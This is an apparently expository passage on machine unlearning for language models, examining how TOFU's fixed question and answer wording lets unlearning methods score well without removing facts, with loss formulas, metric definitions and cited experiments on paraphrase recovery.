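# Template overfitting in tests of fact unlearning, and rephrasing the statements to be forgotten

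## Removing single facts from a language model and scoring the result

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on some of its data. For large language models, the demand comes largely from privacy and copyright law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right to have their personal data erased, and a model that has memorised a home address may print it when prompted. Deleting the source document does not remove its content from the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Training a new model without the document would, but it costs too much to repeat for every removal request. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the existing weights with a short extra round of training.

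That adjustment can fail unnoticed through template overfitting, in which the model stops producing the wording that the method trained against, but the fact can still be recovered through other wording. Whether a test catches this failure depends on how its questions and answers are worded. Much of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which is built from questions and answers about fictitious authors.

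### The request and the ideal result

The *forget set* contains the statements or question-answer pairs that the model should forget. The *retain set* contains examples on which its behaviour should not change. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition of success. Let R be the training data without the forget set. Training involves chance, so training on R many times would produce a distribution of slightly different models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow that same distribution. It is approximate if the distance between the two distributions, measured on either the models' weights or their outputs, is below a chosen tolerance.

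The ideal is thus a model retrained without the forget set. Such a model may still guess some answers correctly or produce a sentence that is half right, so it differs from a model that always answers wrongly. It also differs from a model that refuses every question on the subject, even though refusing discloses nothing.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, distinguish domain-level unlearning, which removes a whole subject area such as the Harry Potter universe, from instance-level unlearning, which removes specific statements such as "Ron is 16 years old." An instance is easier to specify because nobody can list everything in a domain, but a single statement is only one wording of a fact. Xu and colleagues therefore define the proper target as the statement and its paraphrases, including those that never occurred in the training data. They accept that retraining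 without the original statement remains the most feasible standard of comparison.

### Four ways to train a model to forget

A typical unlearning method searches for weights θ that minimise the sum of a forget loss and a retain loss, each averaged over its own set:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\,[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)] \; + \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\,[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)]$$

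The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, so methods differ mainly in the forget loss. In the formulas below, $p_\theta(a|q)$ is the probability the current model assigns to answer $a$ after question $q$, and $p_0(a|q)$ is the same probability before unlearning.

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Where training raises the log-probability of the recorded answer, gradient ascent lowers it, and in its plain form it has no retain loss:

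$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,[\log p_\theta(a|q)]$$

GradDiff, short for gradient difference, adds the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_{F}\,[\log p_\theta(a|q)] - \mathbb{E}_{R}\,[\log p_\theta(a|q)]$$

Maini and colleagues randomly draw one retain example for each forget example, so the compute for a run is proportional to the size of the forget set.

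Both losses share a weakness: a logarithm has no floor. The push against an answer does not fade once the answer has become improbable, and the weights keep moving. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent alone soon drove a model's general performance to zero and its output to gibberish, which they named catastrophic collapse. Their alternative, NPO, treats each forget answer as a rejected response with no preferred response beside it:

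$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(a|q)}{p_0(a|q)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

For each example, the gradient of the NPO loss is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the ratio $p_\theta/p_0$ and β is a positive constant that the researcher sets. The multiplier equals 1 at the start, when $p_\theta = p_0$. With β at 0.5, it falls to about 0.18 by the time the answer's probability is a hundredth of its initial value, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. As β approaches zero, the multiplier stays near 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. Researchers usually pair NPO with a retain loss as well.

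Gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO all act on the probability of the answer's exact wording in the forget set. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) acts on the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers that its layers compute. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU to remove hazardous knowledge across whole fields such as biosecurity. According to *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026), training pushes the activations on forget data towards a random vector of a set length and keeps the activations on retain data close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a common code library for unlearning methods and tests, later applied RMU to TOFU.

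### How TOFU teaches a model facts in order to remove them

Scoring an unlearning method against the ideal result requires a model that was never trained on the facts. For facts learned in pretraining, the huge first stage in which a model learns from web text, building that model takes a lot of compute. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the facts. Their "Task of Fictitious Unlearning" (TOFU) has 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 for each of 200 imaginary authors.

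GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the questions and answers about invented authors. The prompt fixed each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, supplied title words from real books, and left GPT-4 to make up a name and an award. The prompt also asked for 20 questions and answers in a set layout, with the author's full name in the questions and detailed, self-contained answers. A more generic prompt gave less varied results. In a trial batch of 50 authors, most had been born between 1970 and 1980, and most book titles used words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers".

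A model then learns about these authors through fine-tuning, a short further training on a small dataset. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, for five passes over the data, with the question as the prompt and the loss computed only on the answer. Llama-2-7B's score rose from 0.36 to 0.98 and Phi-1.5's from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means that the model reproduced every word of the reference answer. They also fine-tuned the same pretrained models on the retain set only. This *retain model* can stand in for the ideal retrained model without repeating the pretraining, because the invented facts entered only during fine-tuning.

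The benchmark has three splits. Forget01 removes 2 authors (40 questions), forget05 removes 10 (200 questions) and forget10 removes 20 (400 questions). In each case the remaining authors form the retain set.

### From a single answer to a score

ROUGE measures word overlap. TOFU uses a variant called ROUGE-L recall, which is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer. One reference answer in the dataset is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." If a model replaced "Historical Fiction" with "Romance", it would get the fact wrong but still match eight of the ten words and score 0.8.

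Answer probability is the probability a model gives the reference answer when asked the question, raised to the power of one over the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the answer. The exponent keeps long answers from scoring near zero merely because of their length. This measure can show that a model still gives the old answer as much probability as before, even when its first choice is now a different answer.

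The truth ratio compares a correct answer with false ones. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data, so Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase each answer and then write five false versions in a similar format. For Montenegro, the paraphrase is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction" and one false version ends in "Romance" instead. With $\tilde{a}$ for the paraphrase, $\hat{a}$ for a false version and vertical bars for length in tokens, the ratio is:

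$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{mean of } P(\hat{a}|q)^{1/|\hat{a}|} \text{ over the five false answers}}{P(\tilde{a}|q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

As an invented example, suppose the paraphrase has eight tokens and a total probability of 0.0168. Taking the eighth root to adjust for length gives 0.60. Suppose the five false answers have an arithmetic mean of 0.10 after the same adjustment. The truth ratio is then 0.10 / 0.60, or about 0.17, so the model clearly favours the truth. If unlearning lowers the paraphrase's adjusted probability to 0.20 and raises the false answers' mean to 0.18, the ratio becomes 0.90 and the preference has almost gone. A ratio above 1 would mean that the model favours the false answers. Dorna and colleagues instead divide the correct answer's probability by the sum of that probability and the false answers' mean, so a higher value means that more of the fact remains.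 In this example, their score falls from 0.86 to 0.53.

A truth ratio of 0.90 needs a baseline for comparison, since even a model never trained on Montenegro might assign historical fiction a higher probability than romance. *Forget quality*, TOFU's main forgetting score, uses the retain model as that baseline. Each forget question yields one truth ratio from the unlearned model and one from the retain model, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the two sets of ratios. The test statistic D is the largest gap between their cumulative curves, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, between the two models' shares of questions with ratios below that cut-off. The test converts D into a p-value, which is the forget quality. A high value, customarily above 0.05, means that the test detects no significant difference between the two models.

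*Model utility* measures how well the model still performs on questions outside the forget set. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, which are the ROUGE score, answer probability and rescaled truth ratio on each of three sets of questions (the retain set, real authors and general world facts). A single low value reduces the harmonic mean sharply. For example, eight values of 0.8 and one of 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.72 but a harmonic mean of 0.30. Forget quality needs to be read alongside model utility, because a model that produces nonsense may give true and false answers similarly tiny probabilities and so resemble the retain model on truth ratio. Llama-2-7B did produce nonsense after two passes of one baseline method, answering a question about an author's future plans with a phrase that ended in "running running running".

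### The noise in a p-value from 40 questions

*Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates forget quality as $2\exp(-N D^2)$ for a forget set of N questions. On forget01, N is 40, so D can change only in steps of 1/40, or 0.025. One question can therefore change the result from a pass to a fail, since a gap of 12 questions gives a p-value of about 0.055, which passes the usual threshold, while a gap of 13 gives about 0.029, which fails. The 40 questions also cover only two authors, so an accident in how the model learned one of them affects half the sample.

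Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on TOFU with five random seeds, then ran each unlearning method on forget01 once from each resulting model. For some methods, including gradient ascent, the results covered nearly the full range of possible outcomes. Five seeds is a small sample, but enough to cast doubt on any ranking of methods based on one starting model, which the paper describes as common practice. Training each starting model takes roughly ten minutes, so using more seeds would add little time.

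A larger forget set makes D less noisy, but the same D then gives a lower p-value, so scores from different splits are not comparable. Maini and colleagues tested a model that had learned all 200 authors and undergone no unlearning. Its forget quality was 0.0005 on forget01, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ on forget05 and about 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ on forget10. They also scored the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on any of the authors. It reached 0.165 on forget01 but only 0.030 on forget05 and 0.003 on forget10. A model that never learned the facts can therefore fail the 0.05 threshold on both larger splits, presumably because it lacks the answer style that the retain model learned in fine-tuning. Forget quality measures how closely a model resembles the retain model, and the absence of the facts is only part of that resemblance.

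### Where the scoring already uses paraphrases

Maini and colleagues themselves warned that an algorithm might change a model's output only around a particular query and so create "a false promise of unlearning". Their scoring only partly addresses this, because it rewords the answers used in the truth ratio, and therefore in forget quality, but never the questions.

| Score on the forget set | Wording of the question | Wording of the correct answer | Uses the retain model |
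|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | As in training | As in training | No |
| Answer probability | As in training | As in training | No |
| Truth ratio | As in training | One paraphrase | No |
| Forget quality | As in training | One paraphrase | Yes |

Dorna and colleagues regard the reuse of training questions as a source of inflated scores and substitute paraphrased questions in their own evaluations.

Scoring unlearning with reworded answers can be a more lenient test than scoring it with the originals. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and computed forget quality once with the paraphrased answers and once with the originals. Forget quality was far worse with the originals. The standard calculation, which uses paraphrases, showed an improvement over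 the model's state before unlearning, yet the model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word. Paraphrasing corrects for the inflated probability of the trained wording, but here it also hid that the model had retained that wording.

Dorna and colleagues tested how well each score detects a fact that a model knows. They trained 30 models on data that included the forget10 facts, some of them in paraphrased or biographical form, and 30 on data without those facts. They then measured how reliably each score separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their version of the truth ratio reached 0.95, answer probability 0.82 and ROUGE 0.79. Switching to paraphrased answers raised ROUGE to 0.89 but lowered answer probability to 0.71. The truth ratio also uses the probability of a paraphrased answer, but it compares that answer with false ones in similar wording.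 This comparison, rather than the paraphrase alone, probably explains its advantage.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the score used. When Dorna and colleagues combined measures of memorisation, privacy and utility on TOFU, RMU scored 0.52, NPO 0.15 and GradDiff 0.009. GradDiff had the best memorisation score, 0.97, but it forgot so much that it no longer resembled the retain model, and its privacy score was very low. They caution that other ways of combining the measures give very different rankings. Some later studies don't use a retain model and count a fact as forgotten when the model fails to reproduce the answer. Yoon and colleagues object that this rewards suppressing output, whether or not the resulting model resembles a retrained one.

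### Is TOFU an instance-level benchmark?

Xu and colleagues treat TOFU as instance-level and use it to test their method of rephrasing individual statements. Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *FAME*, a benchmark of invented actors in five languages, state that TOFU supports only entity-level unlearning, which removes everything about a person at once. Maini and colleagues, who created TOFU, also describe its task as entity-level, and leave the removal of a single answer about a person to future work.

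The two labels describe different features of the benchmark. TOFU's forget set is a finite list of specific question-answer pairs, unlike a domain such as Harry Potter, and in that sense "instance-level" is a fair description. However, the list represents a request to forget whole people. The difference matters in practice because someone may want a telephone number deleted and a record of awards kept. Savelli and colleagues built a split for such cases, in which some of an actor's 20 facts are in the forget set and others are in the retain set. TOFU puts all 20 pairs about an author in the same set, and no question tests whether another fact about a forgotten author has survived. A method can therefore meet TOFU's request by suppressing whatever follows the author's name, without distinguishing between facts about that author.

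## How fixed wording lets a method score well without removing the fact

A method can meet TOFU's request by suppressing everything that follows an author's name. It can also suppress only the answers to the exact questions in the forget set. TOFU's scores do not easily distinguish this narrower change from real forgetting, because TOFU uses the same questions to teach the facts, remove them and check that they are gone.

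### One question at three stages

A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, includes an invented author called Anara Yusifova. One question about her begins "What's the full name of the author born in" and then gives her birthplace, Baku in Azerbaijan, and her birth date, February 14, 1960. The recorded answer is "The author's full name is Anara Yusifova." Suppose someone asks for her removal.

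Maini and colleagues implant the fact by fine-tuning on this pair. With $q$ for the question, $a$ for the answer and $a_i$ for the answer's i-th token, the loss is:

$$\ell(q,a;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

The sum covers only the answer, so training teaches the model to produce the name after this question, but not to produce the question itself, which includes the date. None of Yusifova's other 19 pairs gives her date of birth, so the model is never trained to produce the date from her name.

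At the unlearning stage, gradient ascent raises the same loss on the same pair. The test then uses that pair again, and TOFU's answer probability is $e^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the loss. Raising the loss from 0.05 to 3 lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05. Gradient ascent thus trains directly on a number that later counts as evidence of forgetting. The truth ratio is only slightly further from the training objective, because it uses a paraphrased answer to the same question.

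A second phrasing, such as "Which writer was born in Baku on February 14, 1960?", is not used at any stage. Whether the model still answers it depends on how far the update spreads beyond the text in the forget set, which the standard scores do not measure. If the model still answers the second phrasing after it has stopped answering the first, Xu and colleagues call this *template overfitting*.

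### A model that refuses one phrasing

A model could retain the facts about every invented author but reply "I do not know the answer" to any question that begins "What is the full name of the author born in". Suppose a test has 40 forget questions that all begin this way. The refusal shares only the word "the" with Yusifova's seven-word reference answer, so its ROUGE score would fall from 1 to 1/7, or 0.14. The other 39 scores would fall by similar amounts. Yet the model would still reply "Anara Yusifova" when asked which writer was born in Baku on that date.

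A refusal is less likely to make the truth ratio falsely indicate forgetting. Suppose the model gives 99% of its probability to refusing and divides the remaining 1% among other answers in the old proportions. The length-adjusted probability of an eight-token paraphrase of the correct answer might fall from 0.60 to 0.34, while the mean for eight-token false answers falls from 0.10 to 0.056. The ratio is 0.17 before and after. Forget quality compares these ratios with the retain model's, so it would not improve.

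Under a different rule, the model answers as the retain model would when a question begins with the chosen phrase, and otherwise answers as it did before unlearning. The two sets of truth ratios are then identical, so the statistic D is zero and forget quality reaches its maximum of 1. Model utility does not suffer, because the retain model knows all the remaining authors. Anyone who rephrases the question can still get every supposedly forgotten fact. Training is unlikely to produce so clean a rule, but the scores would not reveal a partial version either.

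### Question frame, answer frame and task format

Wording can stay fixed at several levels. The *question frame* is the question without its specific details, as in "What's the full name of the author born in [place] on [date]?" The *answer frame* is the matching part of the answer, "The author's full name is [name]." The *task format* is the kind of exercise, such as an open question, a sentence to complete or a multiple-choice item. A test that changes only the question frame can miss a fact that the model would still produce in a different format.

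The answer frame affects scoring as well as training. A wrong answer in the right frame can get a high ROUGE score, as with Montenegro's genre, while a correct answer can score low if it lacks the frame. The bare reply "Anara Yusifova" is correct but scores only 0.29 because it matches two of the seven reference words. Dorna and colleagues warn that ROUGE scores on TOFU can reflect sentence patterns because TOFU's answers are wordy. They contrast TOFU with MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books, whose knowledge questions typically have one-word answers.

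Two of the measures in their library supply an opening for the answer. One prompts the model with "Sure, here is the answer:" and scores what follows. The other, extraction strength, finds the shortest beginning of the reference answer from which the model completes the rest exactly. If unlearning has only taught a model to open with a refusal, the words "The author's full name is" may be enough to make it give the name. Among 12 measures, extraction strength had the best combined score for detecting knowledge and for staying reliable after further changes to the model.

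Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, describe an example involving task format, which comes from Lynch and colleagues. Developers had trained a model on sentence completions, and it had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter series, but it still answered multiple-choice questions about the books accurately.

### Shortcuts that researchers have demonstrated

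Xu and colleagues cite Thaker and colleagues for the claim that minor paraphrases recover facts from models unlearned on TOFU. But Thaker and colleagues did not reword questions in either of their TOFU experiments, which support a different claim.

One experiment joined two TOFU questions into a single prompt, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A model retrained without the forget set made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. Two unlearning methods that did well on separate questions scored much lower on the retained half of the pair. These were a version of preference optimization, which trains the model to refuse, and ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forget-set questions and corrupts the model's input when it finds one. Both tended to treat the whole prompt as a forget question and refuse. They had learned to sort TOFU's prompts into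 two groups, which is easier than removing one fact and keeping another. Gradient ascent's score held steady, though it started lower.

In the other experiment, Thaker and colleagues came close to building the imaginary model with the extra rule by placing a filter after an ordinary model. The filter searched the question and the response for the full name of any author in the forget set and, if it found one, replaced the response with a refusal. It blocked every forget question on forget01 and forget05 and 99.7% on forget10, where it missed one pair that contained only a surname. It did not change any of the retained answers. The model's weights had not changed either, so the model still held every fact.

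Rewording the question would not defeat this filter, so it is not strictly a case of template overfitting. If someone asked which writer was born in Baku, the filter would still trigger as soon as the model produced the name. The filter depends on the name itself, and Thaker and colleagues doubt that a name search could identify people as reliably outside the benchmark. They also note that the filter makes the truth ratio undefined, because it gives any answer containing the name a probability of zero.

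WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, contains a shortcut based on task format. The testing software adds a sentence before each question that identifies it as multiple choice and names its topic. Topics in the retain set generally included the word "college", while those in the forget set did not. ECO's classifier had learned to rely on this difference. Without the added sentence, its accuracy was 37%, worse than chance.

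In another test on WMDP, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each retain question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the data used for unlearning. The original model's accuracy generally rose with this change, but after RMU, accuracy across all subjects dropped by 28%. RMU had evidently made the model react to a term associated with the forget data, even in questions unrelated to that data.

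These experiments show that methods exploit superficial features of a benchmark, but they do not measure how often a reworded question brings back a fact from TOFU. The weaknesses affect a good deal of published work, because 31% of the 72 unlearning papers from 2024 that Thaker and colleagues surveyed used TOFU or WMDP.

### The real and the ideal forget set

Xu and colleagues' wider target, a statement together with its paraphrases, has a formal definition. They write $D$ for the training data and $q$ for the statement that someone wants removed. The *real forget set* contains only exact copies of that statement:

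$$D_f^{\text{real}} = \{x \in D \mid x = q\}$$

The *ideal forget set* adds every statement $x'$ that is equivalent to one of them, which they write as $x' \sim x$:

$$D_f^{\text{ideal}} = D_f^{\text{real}} \cup \{x' \notin D \mid \exists\, x \in D_f^{\text{real}},\ x' \sim x\}$$

A method that overfits to the template succeeds on the real set but fails on the ideal one. The size of the ideal set depends on the meaning of $\sim$, which Xu and colleagues explain only by example, as "paraphrases or logical entailments".

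A paraphrase and the original statement entail each other, but a statement entailed by the original need not entail it in return. "Ron is 16 years old" entails "Ron is a teenager", but a teenager need not be 16. If every entailment counted, the set would also include "Ron is younger than 90", which few people would want a model to forget. The definition also doesn't address facts that follow from two statements together, such as an age worked out from a year of birth and the current date.

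The direction of a question raises a similar difficulty. For Evelyn Desmet, another invented author, TOFU has one question that gives her place and date of birth and asks for her name, and separate questions that give her name and ask for the place and the date. A person would regard these as the same information, but a language model trained on only one direction may fail to answer in the other, as Yusifova's date of birth illustrates. It is therefore unclear whether a test of the ideal set should include both.

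The formula also leaves out paraphrases that occur in the training data, because it adds only statements from outside that data and the real set admits only exact copies. The accompanying text suggests that Xu and colleagues mean to include such paraphrases, and TOFU contains many. For example, four of Desmet's 20 answers mention that her parents were a counselor and a professor. If a request covered only the pair that asks about her parents' professions, the other three would stay in the training data, and a model retrained without the first pair could still learn the fact. It would then meet the usual standard for unlearning but fail a test on the ideal set. TOFU avoids this conflict by removing all 20 pairs about an author at once.

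### Facts that a model learned in only one wording

Template overfitting can occur only if the model could recall the fact from other wording before unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) tested how far this condition holds in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*. They extended two datasets with paraphrases written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eval-DU+ covers 862 facts about 100 invented people, including their family relations, birthplaces and occupations, and TOFU+ covers the fictional authors in TOFU. Some models learned each fact from one description and others from three. Wu and colleagues then measured the average probability that each model gave to the trained text and to unseen paraphrases.

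| Model and dataset | One description: trained text | One description: unseen paraphrase | Three descriptions: trained text | Three descriptions: unseen paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, Eval-DU+ | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Llama3-8B, Eval-DU+ | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Gemma2-2B, Eval-DU+ | 0.97 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Llama2-7B, TOFU+ | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

Models trained on one description per fact recalled the trained text almost perfectly but did much worse on a paraphrase, which complicates tests that use reworded questions. Suppose that unlearning lowers the probability of the trained text from 0.95 to 0.05 but that of a paraphrase only from 0.47 to 0.40. The paraphrase is still almost as likely as before, so the test shows that the method has not removed the fact. If the paraphrase instead starts at 0.12 and ends at 0.10, its low final probability is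 not evidence of forgetting, because the model rarely gave the fact in that wording even before unlearning. A sound test therefore also measures the model's answers to each reworded question before unlearning and excludes the facts it already fails on.

The 0.12 figure for TOFU+ probably exaggerates the problem, because the paraphrases changed the answers too. Wu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to rephrase both the question and the answer, and their score is the probability of the whole reworded answer. In one example, the original answer begins "The author in question is Jaime Vasquez", while the reworded one begins "Jaime Vasquez is the celebrated author". A model could have learned the name perfectly and still score poorly because it assigns higher probability to the original wording. The effect of extra descriptions also suggests this. Learning from three descriptions raised the score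 on unseen paraphrases by about 0.2 on Eval-DU+ but by only 0.04 on TOFU+, as one would expect if the new answer wording lowered the TOFU+ score.

Eval-DU+ gives a cleaner comparison because the style of the sentence matters less. It scores only the keyword at the end, such as "father" in "Reid Perry has Richard Perry as his father". But a model can partly guess such a word, so the 0.47 may overstate how much knowledge carried over to new wording, while the 0.12 understates it. Rewording TOFU's questions and scoring only the name or date in the answer would separate the two effects.

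The table also supports Dorna and colleagues' objection to testing with the training questions. If a model gives 0.99 to an answer in its trained wording and far less in any other, the score for the trained wording overstates what the model knows before unlearning, and the later fall in that score overstates what it has lost. Scores on retained authors have the same bias, because they also come from training questions. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the input raised some unlearned models' scores as much as tenfold.

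### Implanting a fact in several wordings

Wu and colleagues found that facts a model had learned more thoroughly were easier to remove. They unlearned with gradient ascent and with task vectors, a method that trains a copy of the model to overfit the forget set and then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. As they increased the strength of unlearning, they tracked the scores on the target facts and on all other facts, each as a share of its starting value. The area under the resulting curve is 0.5 if both decline at the same rate, and higher if the target facts decline faster. They also computed an area without rescaling the scores.

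Models that learned from three descriptions did at least as well as those that learned from one in 44 of 48 comparisons on unseen paraphrases and 39 of 48 on the trained text. The comparisons covered several models and several choices of unlearning text. Many of the gains were small. For task vectors on TOFU+, the rescaled area, which allows for the models' different starting points, rose from 0.54–0.59 to 0.58–0.65, while the other area rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. All four exceptions on unseen paraphrases were in the rescaled area.

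A model trained on one sentence may store something close to that sentence, so unlearning it has little effect on other ways of eliciting the fact. Training on several descriptions may lead the model to store the fact in a form they all share, so unlearning any one of them would also affect the rest. Wu and colleagues did not test this mechanism. They advise adding paraphrases to the fine-tuning data, but a developer would have to do so before anyone asks for a removal. Until the fact is removed, it is also easier to extract. On Eval-DU+, Llama2-7B's probability for unseen paraphrases rose from 0.47 to 0.68.

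The text around a fact also affects how well it can be unlearned. Wu and colleagues trained another set of models on paragraphs that each summarised everything about one person. When they tried to remove selected facts from these models on Eval-DU+, the rescaled area was mostly close to 0.5, meaning that the models lost neighbouring facts almost as quickly as the targets. Results improved when the request covered everything about a person, or when the paragraphs consisted of separate sentences with one fact each. TOFU has both advantages, since it presents each author's facts in separate question-answer pairs and tests the removal of whole authors. Facts learned from web pages rarely have either, so a method may score better on TOFU than it would on facts from pretraining.

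*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises the same concern. It reports that unlearning looked more reliable on facts implanted by fine-tuning than on facts from pretraining. The effect was consistent across several runs, but they all used the same dataset, and the post does not settle how serious the problem is.

### How templated is TOFU?

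The first 100 question-answer pairs in the Hugging Face copy of TOFU, which cover five authors, are more varied than the "fixed, template-based QA pairs" that Xu and colleagues describe. Only two questions ask for the full name of an author born in a given place on a given date, and their wording differs slightly. One uses "What is" and the other "What's", and one adds the word "dystopian". The first question about each of two other authors begins with "Who is", and no question asks for the fifth author's name.

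Some frames recur. Four questions about one author ask for "some more details" about a book and differ only in the title. Two authors have almost the same question about a notable award. The subjects are more uniform than the wording. For example, every author has a question about the parents' work, but it may use "What was the occupation of", "What were the professions of" or a similar form. These are the first five authors in the file, not a random sample, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

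Two other features are much more regular. The author's name appears in 95 of the 100 questions (misspelled in one) because Maini and colleagues' prompt asked for it. Most answers repeat the name and turn the question into a statement, as in "Chukwu Akabueze was born on September 26, 1965," because the prompt asked for self-contained answers. Overfitting to a shared question frame therefore helps a method less on TOFU than overfitting to the author's name, the usual form of the answers, or the exact wording of each question.

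Some question-answer pairs contain little besides wording. Five of Desmet's 20 answers state that the information does not exist, such as "a definitive number of books written by Evelyn Desmet is not provided". If a model stops producing that sentence, the change can count as forgetting in its score even though there was never a number of books to forget.

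## What the unlearning update suppresses: shared phrasing or fact

Most TOFU answers restate the question, so a forget loss computed over the whole answer covers many words that do not carry the fact. In the answer "Bahraini author Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired," Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, treat only "Love Inspired" as the core, which is 2 of the 12 words. They call such tokens informative and the others structural, including function words and phrases copied from the question. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) makes a similar distinction and describes structural tokens as ones that a model would often produce even without exposure to the forget data. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, provide most of the direct evidence on which part unlearning suppresses. They call the specific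 information *keyword tokens* and the generic phrasing around it *template tokens*.

### Ten answers that share a frame

Suppose gradient ascent acts on ten forget answers, each made up of the same 20 template tokens followed by 5 keyword tokens that spell a different name in each answer. It lowers the average log-probability of all 250 tokens, and 200 of them, or 80%, are template tokens. The template's share of the effect can be even larger, because its identical wording pushes the weights in the same direction in every answer.

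Each token has a gradient, the direction in weight space that changes its log-probability fastest. A small training step follows the average of all 250 gradients, $\bar{g}$. If $g_t$ is the gradient of token $t$ and η is the step size, the step lowers that token's log-probability by about:

$$\eta\, g_t \cdot \bar{g}$$

Assume that every gradient has length 1, that each template position has the same gradient in all ten answers, and that all other pairs of gradients are at right angles. The average then contains ten copies of each template gradient but only one of each keyword gradient, so a template token's log-probability falls by 10η/250 and a keyword token's by η/250. Over a whole answer, the template accounts for 200/205 of the fall, or about 98%. If each of the ten answers used a different template, phrasing would account for 80%.

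The assumption that gradients have equal lengths matters most here. The length of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so a token predicted with near certainty contributes little. If template tokens start at 0.99 and keyword tokens at 0.90, the keyword gradients are about ten times as long, and at first the keyword's log-probability falls about ten times as fast as the template's. The two fall equally fast when keyword gradients are √10, or about 3.2, times as long. Template gradients also grow as unlearning makes the template less probable. Measurement is needed to determine which part a real run suppresses more.

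Suppressing the template alone is enough to produce a good score. If the probability of each of the 20 template tokens falls from near 1 to 0.05 and the name's probability does not change, TOFU's answer probability drops from about 1 to 0.09. NPO does not prevent this. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that NPO's multiplier applies to the answer as a whole, so it weights all the tokens alike. In this example, with β at 0.1, suppressing the template would reduce the multiplier from 1 to about 0.005, and NPO would almost stop lowering the name's probability before the name had been suppressed.

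Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Unlearning What Matters*, also object to weighting every answer token equally in the loss, but they treat the gradients of non-factual tokens mainly as noise that wastes effort and damages other abilities. Random noise partly cancels over many examples, whereas gradients from a shared frame add up, drawing the update away from the fact and making the frame easy to suppress.

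### Comparing the loss on template and keyword

Yoon and colleagues measured the balance on TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name. Their *loss ratio* is:

$$\text{Loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

Each $L$ is the average negative log-probability of the tokens of that kind. A high ratio means unlearning has concentrated on the template. The ratio rose steadily during unlearning. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to rigid wording, with the questions sharing one form, the answers sharing another, and each reinforcing the other.

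The ratio does not show whether the model can still produce the name. Losses of 8 and 4 give a ratio of 2, and so do losses of 0.2 and 0.1, but the model gives a typical keyword token a probability of about 0.02 in the first case and about 0.90 in the second.

Another measurement seems to show the opposite. Yang and colleagues labelled the important tokens in TOFU's answers by hand, with four people reviewing each item. During unlearning, these tokens tended to be among the less probable ones in their answers, which would suggest a loss ratio below 1. However, Yang and colleagues used a method that gives important tokens extra weight, which may itself have lowered those tokens' probability. They also covered TOFU's questions in general, while Yoon and colleagues used only name questions, whose wording is unusually uniform. The tendency is also modest. When Koh and colleagues used the same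 labels to test how well low probability identifies informative tokens on forget10, it scored 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Template tokens may therefore dominate mainly where many forget examples share a frame.

### Supplying the opening words of the answer

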